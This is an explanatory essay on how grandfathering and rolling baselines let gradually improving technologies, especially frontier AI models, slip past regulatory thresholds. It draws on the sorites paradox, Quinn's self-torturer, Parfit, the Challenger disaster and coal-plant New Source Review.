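# Grandfathering and baseline drift in regulating capabilities that grow gradually

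## How a threshold can be passed without any rule being triggered

Grandfathering means exempting things that already exist from a rule that binds new ones, either temporarily or permanently. Regulators often judge a new product against a baseline, which may be existing conditions or a product they have already accepted. Baseline drift occurs when each newly accepted product becomes the baseline for the next, so the baseline moves in small steps and nobody judges the total change. Either process can defeat a rule meant for the most dangerous form of a technology, and baseline drift does so when the technology improves a little at a time.

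Lawmakers have met this problem when regulating power plants, medicines, medical devices, weapons, aircraft and computer exports. It now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers release a succession of models, many only somewhat more capable than the last, while several laws and company policies apply their strictest duties only to models above a stated level.

### Rules that wait for a level

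A threshold rule has no effect until some quantity crosses a line. Drink-driving limits work this way, as do taxes that start at a certain income. Such rules are attractive because they place no burden on anything below the line. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that a line only very expensive AI models cross lets regulators concentrate on the systems most likely to be dangerous and leave small companies and university researchers alone.

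Some of these thresholds lie well beyond any capability that exists when they are set. One reason is that safeguards take time to build. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its rules for dangerous capabilities in December 2023. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that no model was then close to the levels those rules described. The company wanted a way to recognise progress and to plan its response beforehand. The other reason is that setting a threshold early helps keep self-interest out of the judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management as a process in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept at the planning stage, and only later compares its findings with those criteria. A developer that set its threshold after seeing the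 test results, with a finished product and a launch date, would have an obvious motive to set it slightly above those results.

One of the two main kinds of threshold in AI rules is the capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels by their consequences: "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named the company's model Astra as the first to meet that description. OpenAI's *Safety overview*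 (2026) records that the company released Astra two days later with stronger protections, so crossing the threshold triggered safeguards rather than a ban.

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must test it, reduce any society-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can raise or lower the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Computation is only a proxy for danger, but a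 developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards, which is much harder to do with ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as a filter to pick out models for a closer look.

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published document setting out its capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on the idea, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The latest version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. Its main table has a row for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate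 science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In that row, Anthropic lists the protections it will keep up, including automatic filters, special access for trusted users and measures against theft of the model. Another column lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which the company does not promise to do alone.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

Many thresholds contain an easily overlooked comparison. To "significantly help" someone is to help them more than some baseline would have, so whether a model meets the threshold depends on the baseline, which could be a library and a search engine or last year's AI model.

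A fixed baseline is tied to a set date or a named system, and later approvals do not move it. Anthropic's policy has one in a footnote. The relevant threshold covers models that a well-funded team could use to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that it could "otherwise" develop only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world in which the team had only the best AI models of 2023. Without this footnote, an evaluator in 2027 could compare the newest model with those of 2026 and find that it adds very little. A named system can also serve as the baseline. Anthropic promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026).

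A rolling baseline moves forward each time the regulator or the company accepts a new system. It lets a reviewer who knows the previous model well focus on what has changed, and comparing a new system with what people use today may be more informative than comparing it with conditions that no longer exist. But a rolling baseline is dangerous when it is the only one in use.

### Ten per cent at a time

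Suppose that model 0 scores 100 on a capability index, that each successor scores 10% more than the model before it, and that serious danger begins at 200. The regulator does not want to examine every minor release, so it reviews only models that score more than 10% above an accepted predecessor.

| Model | Score | Gain on the model before | Gain on model 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
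| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 7 | 195 | 10% | 95% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |

No model beats its predecessor by more than 10%, so the regulator reviews none of them. Model 7 scores just below the danger line, and model 8 scores above it. The regulator has applied its rule correctly every time. Model 8 scores more than twice as high as model 0, but the rule never required comparing them.

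A stricter trigger increases the number of releases needed to pass the threshold, but not necessarily the time. If each step multiplies the score by 1 + g, the score after n steps is 100 × (1 + g)^n, which passes 200 once n exceeds ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). For steps of 10% that is 7.3, so model 8 is the first to pass. If the regulator reviewed anything above 5%, a developer could take steps of exactly 5% and pass 200 with model 15; at 1% it would be model 70. A developer can reach 200 on the same day in all three cases by releasing smaller updates more often, and one that knows the rule has a reason to do so. A fixed baseline prevents this, because if the regulator reviewed every model more than 50% above model 0, smaller steps would not avoid the review. With 10% steps, it would examine model 5, at 161.

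The example is easier than real regulation in one respect, because it gives regulators an exact score and a known danger line. Anthropic had neither when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against a threshold for automating AI research. The company concluded that the model was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. An unclear threshold makes a rolling baseline more tempting, because "about the same as the last one" may be the only clear answer available.

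### Four separate failures

Model 8 can escape scrutiny by four different routes, and closing one of them may leave the others open.

The simplest way is through an exemption for what already exists. Suppose model 8 scores above 200 and has been on sale for a year when the legislature passes a law requiring safeguards for every new model that scores above 200. The threshold is in the right place and the score is accurate, but model 8 stays on sale without the safeguards because it was released before the law passed. This is grandfathering, and it would happen even if model 8 had arrived in a single leap. Gradual growth adds a complication, because the developer can keep improving model 8 through updates, and somebody has to decide when the updated model counts as new and needs a fresh review. The test for this is called the modification trigger.

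The 10% rule produces approval by resemblance. The regulator approves model 8 because it is close to model 7, which serves as the reference system, meaning the already accepted system to which a new one is compared (US law on medical devices calls it a predicate). The regulator accepted model 7 because it was close to model 6, and so on back to model 0. Such a series of approvals is a comparison chain. Even if every comparison is sound, the first and last systems in the chain can have little in common.

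A regulator can avoid that mistake by examining every model from scratch and still go wrong by measuring marginal risk instead of absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds relative to a chosen baseline; absolute risk is the total risk, whoever causes it. Suppose risk rises in proportion to the index, and the regulator accepts any model that adds fewer than 25 points to the riskiest model already in use. It would approve model 8, which adds about 19 points to model 7, although model 8 scores 114 points more than model 0. The first model it would refuse is model 11, which scores 285. Competition weakens the test further. If a rival already sells a model that scores 214, model 8 adds nothing by this measure, and the rival can say the same of its own model once model 8 is on the market. Even if each review is careful and correct, it doesn't determine whether the total risk has become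 too high.

Finally, the authority can raise the threshold itself. Suppose model 7 scores 195, and the authority raises the line from 200 to 250. Models 8 and 9 then fall below the new line, and by the time model 10 reaches 259 the authority may have raised it again. The authority may have good grounds for a change, such as new experiments showing that a score of 200 is harmless, or it may simply find the line inconvenient. Often both motives are present, and an outsider will struggle to tell them apart unless the authority publishes its evidence. The EU's compute threshold is an example. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on local firms, while experts such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision as the technology advanced.

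Some proposed limits are designed to move. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) called for "evolving" limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, replied in a commentary of the same title that this amounts to having no limits. That goes too far, since OpenAI also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. Still, such a limit will bind only if it is clear who may move it and on what evidence. It also matters whether "people" means people as they are today or people working with the latest AI.

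These failures can compound. A model that was exempt from review may become the reference system for the next one, and every later comparison then traces back to a system that no regulator examined.

### When small steps are harmless, or help

Much gradual growth never causes trouble. If the scores in the example had levelled off at 180, the 10% rule's failure to trigger would have done no harm and avoided unnecessary paperwork. The danger line may also rise for legitimate reasons. Suppose defenders use models 6 and 7 to find and repair the software flaws that model 8 could have exploited. Model 8 may then be no more dangerous when it arrives than model 7 was, and a regulator who moves the baseline would be reflecting the risk accurately. OpenAI hopes for something like this in cybersecurity, with defenders finding weaknesses before attackers do. This is more plausible for software, which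 its makers can often repair in days, than for biological weapons.

Small steps also give people time to learn. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its safeguards with every launch since. When it tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The intermediate releases gave the company's engineers weaker models to practise on before the risks grew, though it might have managed the same improvement without them. Gaps in testing also matter less when capabilities grow smoothly. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and warned that it might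 need proper quantitative predictions later.

A sudden jump removes these advantages. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could do almost no arithmetic until performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may be right about the arithmetic, but the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters for safety, because a break-in to a computer network either works or fails. An index can therefore rise by a steady 10% from one model to the next while the ability that matters goes from almost never working to usually working.

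If a developer went from 100 to 214 in a single release, the 10% rule would at least require a review. But the reviewers would face abilities nobody had seen before and safeguards nobody had tried in use, and they might not think to test for the one ability that mattered. Gradual growth splits the same increase into eight smaller steps, which give reviewers earlier chances to look. They learn from these steps only if somebody examines the models along the way and compares them with model 0 as well as with one another.

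## The argument that one more small step is always acceptable

A regulator that accepts every small increase in capability relies, whether or not anyone spells it out, on a short argument:

- Model 0 is acceptable.
- If a model is acceptable, so is any model that is only negligibly more capable.
- Each model in the series is only negligibly more capable than the one before it.
- Therefore every model in the series is acceptable.

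Few people will object to the starting point, since model 0 may be a spelling checker, and measurement can settle how large each gain is. The argument is weakest in the small-step premise, the claim that a negligible gain never turns an acceptable model into an unacceptable one. With steps of 1%, the capability index in the earlier example doubles by model 70. The argument applies equally to model 1, model 70 and model 7,000, so it implies that all of them are acceptable.

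### Heaps and dangerous models

Philosophers call this form of argument the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, so a million grains are not a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The paradox arises for any word that seems to tolerate tiny differences, such as "old", "tall" or "acceptable".

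The argument also works in reverse. If model 70 is unacceptable, then removing 1% at a time leads to the conclusion that the spelling checker is unacceptable too. So a developer who uses the small-step premise to win approval for its next model gives its opponents an equally good case for banning the first one.

The premise is false when danger has a sharp boundary. If serious harm begins at exactly 200, then the step from model 69, at just under 199, to model 70 crosses that boundary. The critical mass of uranium is a boundary of this kind. But no one can find a sharp boundary for "significantly help", the phrase in Anthropic's weapons threshold, and philosophers disagree about what a blurred boundary is.

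Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, so on their view one step in the series does cross from acceptable to unacceptable. The philosopher Timothy Williamson adds that a person can know that a shade is blue, rather than merely guess correctly, only if the shades right next to it are also blue. By the same reasoning, a regulator can know that a model is acceptable only if a slightly more capable model would be acceptable too. A regulator that approves only what it knows to be acceptable will therefore stop short of the boundary.

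Supervaluationists deny that there is any hidden boundary. They consider every reasonable way of making a word precise and count a statement as true if it holds on all of them. Each way of making "acceptable" precise has a last acceptable model, so it is false that every step is safe, even though no single step crosses the line on all of them. Degree theorists hold instead that truth comes in degrees. If each of 1,000 steps makes "this model is acceptable" less true by a thousandth, then each claim that the next model is acceptable if the current one is would be 99.9% true, yet the 1,000 steps together lead from complete truth to complete falsehood.

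The philosopher Diana Raffman has proposed two further accounts. On the earlier account, the small-step premise is so persuasive because people confuse it with the weaker claim that two neighbouring cases deserve the same verdict when someone considers them side by side. A regulator that compares each product with its immediate predecessor always considers cases this way. Raffman's later theory is that a vague word has many permissible stopping places, none more correct than the others. Speakers working down from the age of 90 may stop calling people old at 70, 67 or 65, but they have to stop before they reach 50.

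All these theories have critics. Many people find it hard to believe in boundaries that nobody could ever discover, and Raffman's later theory makes truth depend on admittedly arbitrary choices. But defenders of all these theories agree that the argument fails. A few philosophers accept some arguments of this kind and therefore hold that there are no heaps and no rich people. Adding a middle category doesn't help much, since a regulator that inserts "borderline" between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" has two unclear boundaries to defend instead of one.

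### The dial that only turns up

Unlike the steps in the paradox of the heap, each step in regulation usually brings some benefit, such as a better product or a new treatment, which is lost if the step is refused. The American philosopher Warren Quinn devised a puzzle with this feature in 1990. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the version in Quinn's collected essays, describes a person who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week the wearer may try out any settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. The wearer may then leave it there or receive $10,000 for advancing it by one setting, but may never turn it back.

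Advancing looks sensible every week, because the wearer feels no worse and is $10,000 richer. At setting 1,000, the wearer has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to be rid of the pain. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain need not be extreme at any one moment for the wearer to want this, because it will last for the rest of their life. The wearer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice rule out such circular preferences, yet each preference seems ordinary.

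The ban on turning back has parallels in regulation. For example, nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it to their own computers, whereas an authority can withdraw a medicine from sale.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong because a step can have an effect even if the wearer cannot detect it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, explain this reply with an experiment in which the wearer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each in words. One setting might get "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7%, while the next gets 96% and 4%. The wearer describes 0 and 1,000 quite differently, so the frequencies must change between some neighbouring settings. Someone who knows this should expect a little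 more pain one step up, even if they cannot feel the difference, and should stop when $10,000 no longer makes up for the added pain.

If the pain of 1,000 steps outweighs $10 million, then the average step brings pain that outweighs its share of the money, so at least some steps must be bad bargains. This assumes that pain and money come in amounts that a person can add up, which defenders of the puzzle dispute.

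The point about detection applies to safety testing. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of 100 dangerous tasks and its successor's true ability is 22%. Chance alone makes the difference between two such scores vary by about six percentage points, so a tester will usually report no significant change. Ten increases of two points each double the success rate to 40%. A tester who ran the same 100 tasks on the first and last models would probably see the gap, because 20 points is about three times the chance variation. Testers can therefore honestly report at every step that a model doesn't differ significantly from the previous one, even though the last model differs significantly from the first.

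Tenenbaum and Raffman think that this reply does not solve the puzzle. In their example, smoking causes cancer through rare mutations, so each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent risk. A smoker who weighs pleasure against risk one cigarette at a time will then either never start or never stop. Under standard theory, it can't be rational to smoke a few and then quit. The same structure could arise with a series of product releases. If each release carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, 70 releases would carry a chance of about 51%, even though the last was no riskier than the first. Examining one release more carefully would not reveal this cumulative risk, which has to be calculated across the series.

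In another of their cases, Barry has mild back pain, and trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept. Yet if Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, he ought to refuse if his pain matches a setting near the top of the dial's worthwhile range. Tenenbaum and Raffman think Barry differs from the self-torturer because he faces a single choice rather than a series.

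"Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" solves the puzzle by treating a life without much pain as a "vague project", like writing a book. No particular afternoon's work is essential to the book, but a writer who reads the newspaper every afternoon instead will never finish it. The paper calls this "top-down irrationality", because the fault lies in the whole pattern even if no single choice was irrational. A vague project requires the wearer of the pain device to stop somewhere but permits any of many settings, even though one more step would earn more money.

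They also imagine a wearer with amnesia, who forgets every earlier step, blames the pain on an accident and expects no further offers. This wearer seems rational at each stage and still ends up in agony. A reviewer who sees only the newest product and the one before it is in much the same position, but because of the reviewer's own rules rather than amnesia.

Quinn's solution was to plan a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a wearer who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26, richer and no worse off, has done nothing irrational. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that someone who passes 25 has little reason to expect to stop at any later point. White finds a different gap in plan-based solutions, which is that a wearer who never makes a plan and drifts to 1,000 has plainly gone wrong without breaking any plan. White therefore judges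 the wearer's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, even if the wearer adopted none. On that view, an authority is not excused by never having set a limit.

Tenenbaum and Raffman may be right that one clear-headed person needs no plan, but Bratman's worry is more realistic for a public agency. The agency's staff change, applicants press for approval, and the official who has to refuse step 26 may have had no part in allowing step 25.

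In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that the self-torturer puzzle is a sorites paradox after all and that it gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. This dispute matters more to philosophers than to regulators, because on either view the wearer should stop well before 1,000, and the next step being small is a poor reason to take it.

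### Many people, each adding a little

The self-torturer controls the whole dial, but in an industry different companies take the steps, and each can truthfully say that its own step made almost no difference. The British philosopher Derek Parfit examined this situation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His case of the Harmless Torturer, which Edmonds (2025) retells, also involves a dial with 1,000 settings. A thousand torturers once had one victim each and turned that victim's dial all the way up. Now each torturer presses a button that moves all thousand victims' dials by one setting. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

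In the chapter *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Parfit argues that each torturer acts very wrongly. He says it is a mistake to think that imperceptible effects cannot matter morally, and that people should ask whether their act belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He applies the same reasoning to more realistic cases. Fishermen on a large lake each take a few more fish, with a trivial effect on any other fisherman's catch, and after several seasons none of them can feed their children. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Parfit thought that common-sense morality developed in small communities, where anyone who did serious harm gave an identifiable person grounds for complaint, and that it works poorly when millions of people each contribute a little to a harm.

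Philosophers still argue about how one torturer can be blameworthy for a difference that nobody can feel. Arntzenius and McCarthy also apply their answer here, arguing that some of the presses must make things worse, so each torturer risks doing harm. Parfit instead appeals to what the group does together. Neither theory is necessary in the fishermen's case, because each extra catch measurably reduces the total and looks trivial only because the loss is spread out. Capability growth is often more like the fishermen's case than the torturers', since a developer's tests may show a definite gain.

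The self-torturer can also stop just by deciding to, but a fisherman who stops alone loses income while the stocks keep shrinking. The fishermen therefore need a limit that covers all of them.

### Why small changes meet little resistance

People can recognise that the sorites argument is flawed and still behave as if it were sound. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) asks how one legal decision can make a later, more drastic one more likely. One of his several answers is "small change tolerance", in which people may accept in stages a change that they would have rejected as a whole, because no stage seems worth a fight. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, part of his later serialisation of the article on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, opens with the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heated water until it dies, an image that some writers on AI risk also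 use. The post presents the story as a parable and does not vouch for the biology.

People let small changes pass partly to protect their reputations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* describes this pressure. Volokh's example is a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. A voter who chooses candidates by their position on so narrow a question may seem a bit extreme to the neighbours, unless they think the ban will lead to broader ones. An official who holds up a routine update because of what the tenth update after it might do faces the same pressure. Courts can drift too, because legal rules are often vague at the edges, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. A judge can extend a precedent to a case just beyond its original terms, and the next judge may start from the extended version.

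The standard objection to slippery-slope arguments is that they would rule out almost any reform, because almost any reform is a small step towards something dreadful. Many predicted slides also fail to happen. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* (Lister, 2006) discusses the claim that same-sex marriage would lead to polygamy. Canada legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2005 and has kept its criminal ban on polygamy. Similarly, speed limits have not risen to 200 miles an hour, although a driver could argue at every limit that one more mile an hour would hardly matter.

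The objection defeats the bare claim that small steps lead to large ones, but it is weaker when someone can identify what leads people from one step to the next. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law-review article, argues that slippery slopes occur primarily in arguments, because actions in law and public policy usually need a justification, and the justification for one action may also support the next. A rolling baseline guarantees this, since every approval becomes a ground for the following one. Speed limits don't work this way, because no legislature has promised to allow any speed close to last year's limit.

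### How people lose sight of the starting point

An official who rejects the small-step premise can still fail to notice that the steps are adding up. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this failure in his own profession. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its careers as the baseline and measured later losses from there, so the next generation treated the smaller stocks it began with as normal. If five generations in a row each see stocks fall by 20%, about a third of the original fish remain, but no generation has seen a loss of more than a fifth. Pauly called this "shifting baselines". He argued from experience and did not measure scientists' beliefs, but better testing would not remove the cause he identified, because each generation can count its fish accurately and still not know how many its predecessors had.

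Assessors of building and industrial projects have a similar problem. *When projects change after assessment* describes a "creeping baseline", which is more likely when they review an amendment to an approved project than a new project, because the frame of reference shifts and narrows.

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traced this process without a change of generations, within one organisation over less than a decade. NASA lost the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, after rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen hot gas damage O-rings on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added heat-resistant putty and made other repairs, and because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Each time, people noticed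 a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. They judged new damage by what the previous round had accepted, so a cautious standard from 1977 had become a very risky one by 1986.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, named the process the "normalization of deviance". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced both managers and engineers that flying was safe. She rejects the idea that anyone was playing Russian roulette and describes what happened as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The successful flights were real evidence, but only about similar conditions, and the last launch was much colder than any before it. Engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade the managers. A study that starts from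 a disaster cannot show how often organisations relax a standard in this way and turn out to be right. The case does show that formal review at every step offers little protection if each review starts from the standard accepted in the previous one.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019) measured how quickly people's sense of normal weather can change. According to UC Davis, the team sampled 2.18 billion Twitter posts with known locations, from March 2014 to November 2016, to see which temperatures prompted people to write about the weather. People commented on temperatures that were unusual for the place and time of year, but they commented less when the same unusual weather returned year after year. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal weather is based on the weather they experienced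 between two and eight years earlier.

The team then checked whether people had adapted to extreme temperatures and found that they had not. The mood of people's posts worsened in such temperatures as much as before, even after they had stopped remarking on them. Moore and colleagues also combined their moving baseline with climate projections. In the results, temperatures rise greatly over this century, but the difference from what people would by then regard as normal stays close to zero. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public, and a person who stops posting about the heat may still worry about it or vote on it. Even so, the study gives regulators a reason not to assume that a technology has stopped harming people because complaints about it dwindle, since people may only have stopped finding the harm worth mentioning.

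### Choosing where to stop

Much of the small-step premise's appeal comes from the fair complaint that a limit of 200, say, usually has nothing special about it compared with nearby numbers. Raffman's idea of stopping places explains why such a limit can still be reasonable. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is reasonable even though 29 or 31 would have served as well, because a limit is necessary and 30 lies within the range that sensible people would accept. That range is not arbitrary, since evidence about crashes and injuries rules out 90. Limits on capabilities need similar evidence about what models can do, which philosophy cannot supply.

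Choosing earlier allows a wider comparison. At setting 300, the self-torturer compares 300 with 301 and prefers 301. Before the device is switched on, the self-torturer can compare all 1,001 settings, and as Tenenbaum and Raffman observe, nobody choosing among all of them would pick the last. Similarly, a regulator that waits until a product is ready for approval can compare it only with the step before. A regulator that draws its line before the series begins can consider the whole range, though it then needs some way of keeping to its decision.

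An early line doesn't have to be permanent. According to White, Quinn held that a reasonable strategy still binds if it correctly anticipated all the facts, but that new information can justify revising it. A developer that reaches 200 and observes that 201 is hardly any different has no new information, because everyone already knew that when they chose the line.

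## Exempting what already exists: power plants and old medicines

Legislators can seldom set a rule before the things it regulates exist. American utilities already ran many coal-fired power plants when Congress set the first national emission limits for such plants in 1970. When Congress first required proof that medicines work, in 1962, doctors were already prescribing thousands that had never met that test. Both laws were more lenient with existing plants and medicines than with new ones. The exemption for power plants had no end date, and some of the plants it protected still burn coal. Most of the existing medicines were exempt for two years, after which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out to evaluate them all.

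### Why lawmakers exempt what already exists

*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "grandfathering" to the voting laws of the segregated American South. States set up barriers to voting but exempted anyone whose grandparent had been eligible to vote, which excused white citizens and almost no Black ones. The reasons for modern exemptions are usually cost, fairness or politics.

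Cost is the strongest of these grounds. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, describes a factory that fitted a scrubber, a device that cleans smoke, five years before a better and cheaper model appeared. A new factory should buy the better model, but the old factory would have to remove its scrubber and buy a second one. If the old scrubber removes 80% of the pollution and the new one 90%, the old factory would be spending that money to remove only another ten percentage points, compared with the full 90% for a new factory. Shavell concludes that the law should sometimes let the old factory keep its existing scrubber.

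This reasoning applies only to precautions that last, such as equipment, the layout of a building or the training of an airline's mechanics. It gives no reason to exempt anyone from work that has to be done every year. If regulators learn that tanks of toxic waste need more frequent inspection, an old company can inspect them as cheaply as a new one. The argument is also weaker for a factory that never had a scrubber, because fitting one would bring the whole reduction in pollution rather than just improve on what an older scrubber already achieved. Most of the power plants that Congress exempted had never had scrubbers.

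Fairness supports exemptions because owners invested under the old rules and could not have planned for the new ones. But an owner who built a plant in 1965 expecting to use it for 30 years can hardly claim 60 years on that ground. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that fairness cannot justify an exemption without significant limits. Shavell accepts that people rely on settled rules but rejects the claim that necessary changes in the law would discourage too many people from investing.

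The political case may explain more of the actual laws than the other two. Existing owners can organise against a rule, as California motorists did in the 1960s when they fought off a requirement to fit pollution controls to cars they already owned. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, adds that established companies may want strict rules for newcomers because these keep competitors out. Environmental groups often support the same rules as a sign of progress, and legislators can place most of the cost on factories that haven't been built and so have no workers or voters to object. A law without an exemption might therefore never pass. This is a serious argument for accepting one, but it doesn't settle how long the exemption should last.

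### Repair the old plant or build a new one?

The main argument against grandfathering is that it leads people to keep old things longer. In Stavins's model, a firm runs a machine until the yearly cost of maintaining it, which rises with age, equals the net revenue it earns. A rule that makes new machines more expensive discourages firms from building them until the price of the product rises. Old machines that are exempt from the rule then earn more, so their owners can afford to maintain them longer.

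Consider the owner of an ageing 100-megawatt coal boiler who wants another 20 years of electricity. Repairing the boiler costs $40 million, and running it costs $12 million a year. A new boiler costs $130 million to build and, being more efficient, $6 million a year to run. A scrubber adds $60 million to the price of the new boiler, or $70 million if the owner has to fit it to the old one, and costs $1.5 million a year to operate. These numbers are invented, but the scrubber costs lie within the ranges that Bialek and colleagues take from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Leaving interest aside, the owner faces these totals:

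| Rule | Repair the old boiler | Build a new one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pollution rule | $280 million | $250 million | Build |
| Scrubbers on new boilers only | $280 million | $340 million | Repair |
| Scrubbers on both | $380 million | $340 million | Build |

Suppose the old boiler emits 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, and a new one emits 6,000 tons, or 600 with a scrubber. With no rule, the owner replaces the old boiler and emissions fall to 6,000 tons. If the rule covers only new boilers, the owner repairs the old one and emissions stay at 10,000 tons, which is worse than with no rule. If the rule covers both, emissions fall to 600 tons.

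Lawmakers can get the third result without regulating every old boiler, by treating a boiler as new if it gets a $40 million repair. An owner who makes the repair must then also install a scrubber, so building a new plant becomes cheaper. But the owner can divide the work into eight $5 million jobs and call each one maintenance, so the effectiveness of this kind of grandfathering rule depends on its modification trigger, which defines the work that ends the exemption.

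Whether an exemption raises total pollution depends on the equipment. Stavins expects the worst results where equipment lasts for decades, new versions are much cleaner, and old ones get dirtier with age. Cars don't last as long as power plants, and the harm from exempting old cars was brief. Stavins cites a study by the economist Howard Gruenspecht of the stricter limits on new American cars from 1981. Sales of new cars fell by 2–5% as people kept old ones longer, and carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years. By 1990, emissions were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the stricter limits.

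### How a plant loses its exemption

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to set emission standards for new industrial plants and left existing ones largely to the states. A large coal boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from its coal. Its owner could usually meet that limit by buying low-sulfur coal. Congress expected new boilers that met the standard to replace the old ones as they wore out.

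In 1977, disappointed with progress, Congress required new coal plants to remove a fixed share of the sulfur, up to 90%, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. It also created New Source Review (NSR), under which a company must get a permit before it builds or modifies a major source of pollution. The applicant has to use the best available control technology or, where the air already fails national standards, achieve the lowest emission rate possible. Between 2002 and 2014, permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days. The 1977 changes widened the gap between the requirements for old and new plants, which gave owners more reason to keep old plants running.

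NSR was supposed to close that gap eventually, because an old plant that made a "major modification" would lose its exemption. The statute defines a modification as any physical or operational change that increases the amount of any pollutant a plant emits. EPA regulations exclude "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" from that definition. Every boiler needs new parts at some point, so owners and regulators have argued ever since about what the exclusion covers.

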